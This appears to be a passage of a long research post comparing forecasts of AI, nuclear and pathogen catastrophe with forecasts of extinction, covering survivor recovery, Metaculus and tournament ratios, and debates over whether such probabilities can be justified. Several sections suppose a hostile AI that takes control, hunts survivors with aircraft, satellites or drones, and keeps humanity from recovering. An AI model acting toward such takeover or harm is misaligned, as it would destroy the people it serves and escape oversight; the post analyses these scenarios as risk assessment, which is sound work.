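Rodriguez herself raises the problem of lost skills. More than 100 well-equipped men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did. She replies that modern survivors would have books, matches, knives and plastic bottles, and that a popular survival handbook contains almost all the information that stranded explorers needed. But practising a skill while hungry is harder than reading about it, and she lists this among her uncertainties.

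One commenter worried that people would live by scavenging instead of farming. A scavenging economy shrinks as the leftovers run out, people learn few useful skills from it, and those with the most weapons gain the most. Another commenter pointed out that the calculation for the first case starts with four billion people in groups, even though Rodriguez expects violence to have killed about 99% of them by then. The criticism is fair, but her third case starts with only 800,000 people, and the risk of extinction stays low under most of her assumptions.

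Violence is a more serious problem. Rodriguez expects fighting to subside once there is enough food for everyone left. As a commenter replied, people also fight for power and revenge, and survivors might regain terrible weapons long before they rebuilt courts or treaties. Her conclusions also leave out the possibility of a second catastrophe or a decline over centuries, so they don't show that humanity would be safe in the long run.

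Other readers thought she was too pessimistic. If half of humanity died in a pandemic, the survivors would have twice as much food, farmland and machinery per person. The Black Death did not reduce food production per survivor. Another commenter noted that the 800 million survivors of the second case would be about as many as lived in 1750, with far better crops and scientific knowledge. I find these points persuasive for disasters that leave factories and fields intact.

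### Forecasts of recovery

Metaculus' *Will human population size recover to 5 billion by 3000CE* assumes that the population falls below 400 million by 2100 and that extinction doesn't follow within twenty years. The forecast chance of recovery was 65.9% in December 2024 (25 forecasters), 75% in October 2025 (28) and 60.6% in June 2026 (31). With so few forecasters, these changes probably mean little.

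The companion question, Metaculus' *Will extinction occur within 20 years of the human population falling* (2021), covers the worlds that the recovery question leaves out. Its forecast has stood at 29% as well as the 22% mentioned earlier. Using the higher figure, 100 worlds in which the population falls below 400 million would turn out like this:

- In 29, humanity dies out within twenty years.
- In 43, the population is back to five billion by 3000.
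- In 28, neither happens.

The last group includes very different futures. Humanity might die out later or remain poor for centuries, but it might also rebuild a rich civilization of two billion people who prefer small families. Failure to reach five billion is therefore weaker evidence of permanent collapse than it seems.

The forecasters also seem to disagree about how fast a population would recover. On Metaculus' *If the human population declines to fewer than 100 million* (2020), 56 people estimated that the population would take 1,300 years to get back above one billion, which is growth of about 0.18% a year. At that rate, 400 million people would need about 1,400 years to reach five billion, centuries after the deadline in 3000. Forecasters may expect a world of 100 million to have lost more of its technology and so to grow more slowly.

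### When the cause does not stop

Most of these arguments depend on the danger ending. A nuclear winter passes within a decade, fallout fades, and a pathogen runs out of people to infect. An AI system that remained in control after killing most of humanity would still be a danger to the survivors.

Suppose a danger has a 1% chance each year of wiping out the survivors. They have a 90% chance of outlasting it if it ends after ten years, but only about a 0.01% chance if it continues for 900 years.

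A hostile AI would also undermine several of Rodriguez's reasons for optimism. She doubts that weapons of mass destruction could kill all the remaining survivors, because people struggling to survive could hardly use them and the targets would be small groups scattered across the world. An AI that still had aircraft, satellites and factories would have neither problem. The fires and radios that help survivors find each other would also reveal their location to the AI.

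The calculation about independent groups changes most. If there is a probability c that one cause kills every group, the chance of extinction becomes:

c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

With 80 groups and a 90% failure rate for each, the second part is almost zero. If c is 20%, the probability of extinction is just over 20%, and adding more groups would hardly reduce it. One of the commenters who thought Rodriguez too pessimistic made a similar point about war, expecting most of the extinction risk to come from much larger future arsenals, including billions of robotic drones that hunt down survivors, even in bunkers.

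An AI might kill survivors without hunting them down if it made the whole planet uninhabitable, as in the tournament's oxygen and cooling scenarios. *Extinction of the human species* considers total extinction very hard to cause, even through several disasters at once, but treats the loss of control over a superhuman AI as the AI scenario most directly linked to it. Environmental change could also limit a surviving population without any AI. Greaves gives the example of extreme climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support.

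However, many AI disasters would have a temporary cause. If a faulty system started a nuclear war, it would probably stop working when the power failed, and the survivors would face the same problems as after any other nuclear war. Even an AI that took control on purpose might ignore people who posed no threat, as some tournament participants argued, or keep some of them alive, as Ryan Greenblatt expected.

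However, an AI that left some people alive might still prevent them from recovering. An AI that ignored a million villagers might act against a billion people with power stations and an army, because they would be rivals again. The human population could then stay small for as long as the AI remained in control. The colonization of the Americas is a partial comparison. *Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate that epidemics that arrived with European colonists killed 90% of the Indigenous population. Many peoples survived, but the colonists stayed, and the survivors never regained most of their land.

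An AI might also lose control because its machines break down or rival systems destroy it. Suppose that each year it has a small chance *a* of killing the last survivors and a small chance *b* of losing control for good. The chance that humanity outlasts its control is then roughly *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*). If both are 1%, humanity has a 50% chance, and if *a* is 1% and *b* is 4%, it has an 80% chance. A larger surviving population would lower *a*, since more people in more places are harder to kill.

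## What the ratio of extinction to catastrophe forecasts shows

The ratio of a group's extinction forecast to its catastrophe forecast varies widely with the group, the danger and the deadline. For AI, it ranges from 1% to 100%. In the table's tournament rows, the experts' medians for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results. The other medians come from Hadshar and from the Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* (XPT is the tournament's abbreviation).

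| Source and group | Danger | Events compared | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | AI | Under 5,000 alive ÷ a tenth dead | 1% | 4.1% | 18% |
| 2022 tournament, AI experts | AI | Same | 5.7% | 22% | 25% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Nuclear weapons | Same | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| 2022 tournament, nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons | Same | 2% | 3.5% | 6.9% |
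| 2022 tournament, general existential-risk experts | Nuclear weapons | Same | 3% | 5.5% | 9.7% |
| Public survey beside the tournament | Nuclear weapons | Same | 25% | 17% | 20% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Engineered pathogens | Same | – | – | 1.3% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Non-human causes such as asteroids | Same | 15% | 9.3% | 8.6% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | All causes | Same | 1.2% | 7.8% | 11% |
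| 2022 tournament, domain experts | All causes | Same | – | – | 30% |
| Oxford survey, 2008 | AI | Extinction ÷ a billion dead | – | – | 100% |
| Oxford survey, 2008 | Nuclear wars | Same | – | – | 10% |
| Metaculus, weighted, September 2023 | AI | Near extinction ÷ a tenth lost | – | – | 55% |
| Metaculus, weighted, September 2023 | Nuclear war | Same | – | – | 2% |
| 2023 project, concerned group | AI | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse ÷ 60% dead | – | – | 63% |
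| 2023 project, sceptics | AI | Same | – | – | 12% |

Two rows are directly comparable only if they define both catastrophe and extinction the same way. In practice, only the rows from the tournament and the public survey alongside it do. The best comparison is between the superforecasters' ratios for AI and nuclear weapons, because 88 superforecasters answered each question. The experts' ratios are harder to compare because the AI and nuclear experts are different people, about 30 in one group and 13 in the other. The pathogen figures come from the closing survey, which some participants skipped.

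Most of the difference between Metaculus's 55% and the superforecasters' 18% may come from the definitions. Metaculus users gave a 22% to 29% chance of extinction if the population fell below 400 million. Multiplying 55% by that chance gives 12% to 16%, which is close to the superforecasters' 18%. The comparison is rough because the 22% to 29% estimate covers a fall from any cause and comes from only a few dozen forecasters.

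The 2023 project's ratios would also be lower if they were measured against the ten percent line.

### What experts and superforecasters disagree about

The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 is 7.9 times the superforecasters'. That is the product of two factors: the experts thought a catastrophe was 5.6 times as likely, and their ratio of extinction to catastrophe was 1.4 times as high. So the groups mostly disagreed about how likely AI was to kill a tenth of humanity, and were fairly close on how often such a disaster would go on to kill nearly everyone.

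The pattern was reversed for nuclear weapons. The nuclear experts gave a catastrophe only twice the probability that the superforecasters did, but their ratio of extinction to catastrophe forecasts was 3.7 times as high. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of a nuclear conflict. This fits the written rationales, in which some participants believed that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global nuclear war would cause one.

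Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, finds a similar pattern for biological dangers. He used the tournament's forecasts to estimate the yearly harm from new biotechnology. The experts' forecasts implied yearly mortality 20 times as high as the superforecasters' forecasts did, but a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high. The gap between the groups was therefore seven times as large for extinction as for deaths in general.

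Clancy's report also shows why the difference matters for decisions. He asks whether speeding up science does more good than harm. If the only harm were the ordinary deaths in these forecasts, the benefits would easily outweigh it. Once he includes extinction, the answer depends on whose forecasts he uses. In one version of his model, the experts' figures make speeding up science a bad choice for anyone who values the future at more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' figures, it is a bad choice only for someone who puts a very high value on the distant future.

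For AI, the remaining disagreement about survivors concerns mainly the years before 2050. Subtracting the 2050 medians from those for 2100 leaves the probability that each group assigned to the second half of the century:

- Superforecasters: (0.38% − 0.03%) ÷ (2.13% − 0.73%) = 25%
- AI experts: (3% − 1.1%) ÷ (12% − 5%) = 27%

This calculation suggests that both groups expected about one in four AI catastrophes after 2050 to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. For catastrophes between 2030 and 2050, the same subtraction gives about 4% for the superforecasters and 23% for the experts. These figures are approximate, because an extinction in 2052 could follow a catastrophe in 2049.

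### How many deaths fit one ratio

The ratio only loosely limits how many people an AI catastrophe would kill. If the superforecasters' medians were one person's forecasts, that person would see a 17.8% chance that an AI catastrophe by 2100 would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The remaining 82.2% covers every outcome in which at least a tenth of humanity dies and at least 5,000 people survive.

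The average death toll is lowest if every disaster in the second group barely reaches the ten percent line:

0.178 × 100% + 0.822 × 10% = 26%

It is highest if every disaster in that group leaves just over 5,000 people alive:

0.178 × 100% + 0.822 × 99.9999% ≈ 100%

So the same two forecasts are consistent with any average from 2.2 billion deaths, where a typical AI catastrophe leaves more than seven billion survivors, to almost 8.3 billion, where every catastrophe kills almost everyone. The experts' figures are consistent with an average death toll of 32.5% to almost 100% of humanity.

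A forecast at the ninety-five percent line would narrow the range. Call *r* the share of catastrophes that end below 5,000 people and *s* the share that kill at least 95% of humanity, which can't be smaller than *r*. Then:

lowest average = r + 0.95 × (s − r) + 0.10 × (1 − s)

highest average = s + 0.95 × (1 − s)

| Share of AI catastrophes that kill at least 95% | Lowest average death toll | Highest average death toll |
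|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 20% | 28% | 96% |
| 50% | 53% | 97.5% |
| 90% | 87% | 99.5% |

The extra forecast helps a lot if *s* is high but very little if it is low. If only a fifth of catastrophes kill at least 95% of humanity, the rest can still kill anything from 10% to just under 95%. Asking what share of catastrophes would kill at least half of humanity would then be more useful. If only that same fifth did, the average death toll would have to lie between 27% and 60%. The tournament's participants didn't forecast either threshold, and borrowing *s* from Metaculus would be unwise because its median there fell from 68% to 20% within a year.

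Multiplying the expected death toll if a catastrophe happens by the probability of one gives the expected number of deaths from AI catastrophes this century. For today's population, that is between 46 million and 177 million on the superforecasters' medians, and between 324 million and almost a billion on the experts'. The ranges don't overlap, so the experts expected more deaths, whatever each group believed about how many people would survive a catastrophe.

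### When nobody holds the group's ratio

These calculations treat a group's medians as one person's opinion. Five invented forecasters show what can go wrong:

| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Own ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| B | 2% | 1.8% | 90% |
| C | 5% | 0.1% | 2% |
| D | 10% | 9% | 90% |
| E | 20% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Median | 5% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

Dividing the median extinction forecast by the median catastrophe forecast gives 10%, but nobody in the group holds a view near 10%. Three people think an AI catastrophe would almost certainly leave survivors, and the other two, B and D, think it would almost certainly kill everyone. The median of the individual ratios is 2.5%, which matches at least one person's view but gives no indication of what B and D think.

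The mean of the five ratios is 37%, but dividing the mean extinction forecast (2.28%) by the mean catastrophe forecast (7.6%) gives 30%. Someone who trusts the five forecasters equally and adopts the average of their probabilities should put extinction at 30% on learning that a catastrophe will happen. This figure is lower than the mean ratio because E, who expects a catastrophe to leave survivors, gave catastrophe the highest probability and so has more weight in the calculation.

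The choice of average would matter just as much for the real forecasts. In a comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the researcher Vasco Grilo points out that the superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2030 was one in a million, while the highest forecast was 10%. With 88 forecasters, that forecast alone puts the mean at 0.11% or more. The superforecasters' median for catastrophe was 0.01%, so anyone who took the mean for extinction from one table and the median for catastrophe from another would get an impossible ratio of more than 1,000%.

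An individual's own forecasts avoid this problem. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose figures Hadshar cites, put the chance that power-seeking AI systems would do damage on the scale of $1 trillion by 2070 at about 13.5%, and the chance of existential catastrophe by the same date at 5%. The ratio is about 37%, and it reflects one person's view. It isn't comparable with the tournament's ratio, though, because $1 trillion of damage is a much lower threshold than the deaths of a tenth of humanity, and some existential catastrophes leave people alive.

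The tournament's organizers could find out how participants' ratios were spread by dividing each person's extinction forecast by their catastrophe forecast. The institute made this kind of calculation in 2026 for AI's share of total risk. Until someone does it here, an 18% ratio could mean that most superforecasters had ratios near 18%, or that they split into two groups, as in the table.

### Filling in the missing death tolls

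Grilo has also estimated how likely extinction is after population losses of different sizes. He took Metaculus forecasts for the chance that each danger would reduce the population by 10% and by 95% this century. He assumed that all losses between 10% and 95% were equally likely, as were all losses above 95%. He took the chance that a given loss would lead to extinction from Luisa Rodriguez's estimates for a collapse, which depend on how badly the disaster damages infrastructure and the climate.

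The last two columns below leave out the small probability that Grilo gave to extinction after losses under 10%.

| Danger | Loss of 10% to 95% | Loss above 95% | Extinction after either | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.40% | 7.20% | 2.80% | 29% |
| Nuclear war | 9.22% | 0.38% | 0.25% | 2.6% |
| Synthetic biology | 8.74% | 0.86% | 0.22% | 2.3% |

All three dangers had the same chance of causing a catastrophe, about 9.6%. AI's extinction risk is more than ten times as high as that of the other two only because Metaculus users expected three-quarters of AI catastrophes to kill more than 95% of people. In the model, AI-caused losses above 95% lead to extinction 39% of the time, compared with less than 1% for smaller losses.

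The result therefore depends heavily on one Metaculus forecast, which later fell. The same method gives an AI ratio of 12% instead of 29% with the 30% that forecasters gave in autumn 2025, and 9% with the 22% from August 2025.

Grilo assumes equally likely losses, which gives an average initial death toll of 86% for AI catastrophes and 54% for nuclear ones. Other patterns of loss could put the average anywhere from 74% to 99% for AI and from 13% to 95% for nuclear war, so the assumption matters much more for the nuclear estimate.

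Rodriguez's estimates also assume that the disaster has ended, so they are too low if an AI stayed in control and wanted the survivors dead. Grilo acknowledges that his weights for the different kinds of damage are guesses, but argues that a model built on guesses is often better than guessing the final answer.

### Total, survivable or noise

The forecasts differ on whether AI disasters would tend to kill everyone. The Oxford survey and the 2024 Metaculus forecasts seem to suggest that they would, but the tournament forecasts don't. The superforecasters' medians in the tournament imply that more than 5,000 people would survive in 82% of AI catastrophes, and the AI experts' medians imply 75%.

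There is much better support for the weaker claim that AI disasters are more likely than other disasters to kill everyone. The superforecasters' ratio for AI was five times their ratio for nuclear war by 2030, more than seven times by 2050 and almost ten times by 2100. The AI ratio was ten times the nuclear ratio in the Oxford survey and about 26 times in the 2023 Metaculus forecasts. Astral Codex Ten suggests that tournament participants gave AI the highest extinction risk because it could hunt down survivors. A nuclear war would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and the participants thought nobody would target the Arctic tundra or remote Pacific islands.

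Another reading is that most AI catastrophes would leave survivors. Astral Codex Ten arrives at this reading while trying to explain the superforecasters' low numbers. Doubts about whether anyone will build superintelligence would lower the forecasts for both catastrophe and extinction, so they can't explain the gap between the two. The post concludes that these forecasters must have expected AI to kill many people but not everyone, and describes three ways this could happen. People might win a war against the AI. The AI might cause a disaster, for instance by helping terrorists build a biological weapon, without being capable enough to kill everyone. Or it might defeat humanity and let people go on living in some form.

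This is probably the right reading of the medians, as long as "survivors" does not mean "most people", since a few thousand survivors would be enough for a catastrophe not to count as extinction.

The 18% may also combine two very different kinds of disaster. Suppose that accidents and deliberate misuse of AI end in extinction 2% of the time, as in the superforecasters' forecasts for nuclear weapons, and that a hostile takeover by AI does so 60% of the time. A ratio of 18% then means that takeovers make up about 27% of AI catastrophes. Their share would be about 4% at the 2050 ratio of 4%, and the 2030 ratio of 1% would be too low to include any takeovers. These percentages are invented, but they show that the ratio could rise even if each kind of disaster stayed equally likely to end in extinction, as long as forecasters think takeovers become possible later than accidents.

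Someone who expects no takeovers should therefore give a low ratio. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) doubts that AI systems will act on motives of their own, but expects governments and criminals to be able to do terrible damage with them. It argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit. If that is true of AI, the ratio for AI should be close to the 1% or 2% that the superforecasters gave for engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons.

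The third possibility is that the ratios mostly reflect noise in very small probabilities. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, analysed the individual forecasts of extinction by 2100 and expressed them as yearly risks. Converted back into totals for the whole period, the AI forecasts look like this, leaving out seven forecasts of exactly zero:

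| Position among 156 forecasts above zero | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|
| 5th percentile | About one in a million |
| Median | 1% |
| 95th percentile | 37% |
| Highest | 92% |

The 95th percentile of the yearly risks was 489,000 times the 5th. The method of averaging mattered much less, although Grilo found that the highest of the common averages was 22 times the lowest. With forecasts this far apart, a ratio of two medians can change a lot when a few forecasters join or leave.

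Hadshar gives medians for the fifth of superforecasters who were best at predicting other people's answers. These imply an AI ratio of 10% by 2030, 0.4% by 2050 and 4.8% by 2100. The swings are probably noise, since the medians come from only 16 people. It is hard to think of a theory of AI under which a catastrophe would become far less likely to end in extinction by mid-century and then far more likely.

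Part of the rise over time may be an artefact too. The superforecasters' AI ratio grew eighteenfold between 2030 and 2100, but their nuclear ratio also grew ninefold, even though there is less reason to expect nuclear wars to become much deadlier late in the century than to expect this of AI catastrophes. The deadline explains some of this, because a war in 2028 could cause an extinction that happens after 2030. Forecasters may also have picked a convenient tiny number for 2030. Their median AI forecasts for that year were one in a million for extinction and one in ten thousand for catastrophe, which gives a ratio of 1%. If the median extinction forecast had been one in 100,000, the ratio would have been 10%.

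Rounding can raise a ratio as well as lower it. In the public survey, the median forecast for nuclear extinction was 1% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Many respondents probably treated 1% as the smallest answer they could give. The ratios of 17% to 25% are therefore weak evidence that the public expects a nuclear war to kill everyone, even though they are far above the nuclear experts' ratios. Forecasts this small can also change depending on whether people answer in percentages or odds.

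But noise would not put AI above nuclear weapons at all three dates, in both pairs of expert and superforecaster medians, and on Metaculus. The order of the dangers is therefore fairly good evidence of what forecasters believe, as is the superforecasters' view that most AI catastrophes this century would fall short of extinction. The difference between 18% and 25% is not good evidence of their beliefs, and the 1% for 2030 deserves almost no weight.

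### Can anyone justify such a probability?

Forecasters may hold these beliefs sincerely but without good grounds. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on any probability of extinction from AI, because nobody can justify one.

A car insurer can justify a forecast with records of similar drivers, but forecasters of extinction from AI have no such reference class, or set of comparable past events. People have proposed using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence of how likely people are to build a superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

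Scientists can also calculate a risk from a well-tested theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help scientists estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. AI risk depends on future technology and politics, for which there is no comparable theory.

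Forecasters are left to rely on judgment, and those in the tournament disagreed widely. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' rationales and found mostly speculation of the kind anyone might offer, with no quantitative models behind it.

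Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record would not help much either. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does too, except that she never goes below 1%. Her forecasts of rare disasters could be thousands of times too high. But the two differ only on the 1% of questions where the true probability is below 1%, and even there her mistakes barely affect her score. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that telling the two apart would take about a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

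Waiting until 2100 wouldn't settle which forecast is more accurate, as Astral Codex Ten also notes. If humanity survives, a forecaster who put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.4% will have given survival a 99.6% chance, and one who put it at 3% will have given survival a 97% chance, so the outcome would be almost no evidence for either forecast over the other.

If forecasters exaggerate the chance that anyone will build a dangerous AI, both of their forecasts are too high by about the same factor, and the error cancels when we divide one by the other. But the ratio is distorted if forecasters never go below a certain number. Suppose the true probabilities are 2% for catastrophe and 0.02% for extinction, a ratio of 1%. A forecaster who never writes less than 1% would report 2% and 1%, a ratio of 50%. By Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, nobody could detect this mistake from the forecaster's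 record.

They also suspect that forecasts are too high because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They argue that the logarithmic score encourages high answers too, because a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. But nobody would be left to receive that penalty after extinction, so the score may inflate only the catastrophe forecasts, which would make the ratio too low.

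Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about what governments do with the numbers. Even a 1% chance of billions of deaths could seem to justify drastic measures, such as stopping AI development, because the expected harm is so high. They think a government needs reasons it can explain to the people those measures would burden. They also doubt that officials understand the figures. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%. When they reposted *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in 2026, they added a preface saying that current estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone.

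Some people who give such numbers acknowledge the uncertainty. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called a 10% estimate "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defends numerical forecasts of AI risk. Molly Hickman worked at Metaculus when she wrote it and had previously worked at the Forecasting Research Institute. She argues that everyone makes forecasts about AI, including Narayanan and Kapoor when they say that policies to restrict it are likely to increase existential risk. People interpret words such as "negligible" very differently, while a number at least makes the speaker's meaning clear.

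She also values the changes in a forecast more than its exact level. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, news reports contradicted each other about whether it would. The Metaculus forecast rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before the invasion. She thinks AI forecasts could similarly show how new evidence affects opinion. This is a good argument for forecasting wars, but the invasion proved the forecasters right within months, whereas a rising forecast of extinction by 2100 might reflect new evidence or only a change of mood.

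In another example, Hickman imagines a person who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and the chance of a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%. After such an attack, this person raises the first estimate to one in a thousand. These estimates are inconsistent. If the attack has a 1% chance and leads to existential catastrophe one time in a thousand, the risk was at least one in 100,000 from the start. The highest consistent estimate after the attack is one in ten thousand. Even a professional can make this mistake with tiny conditional probabilities, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's caution, but readers can find and correct it only because Hickman wrote down numbers.

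A commenter on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI would make it worse. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. The commenter replied that governments should also check whether those policies would be good enough if the risk is high.
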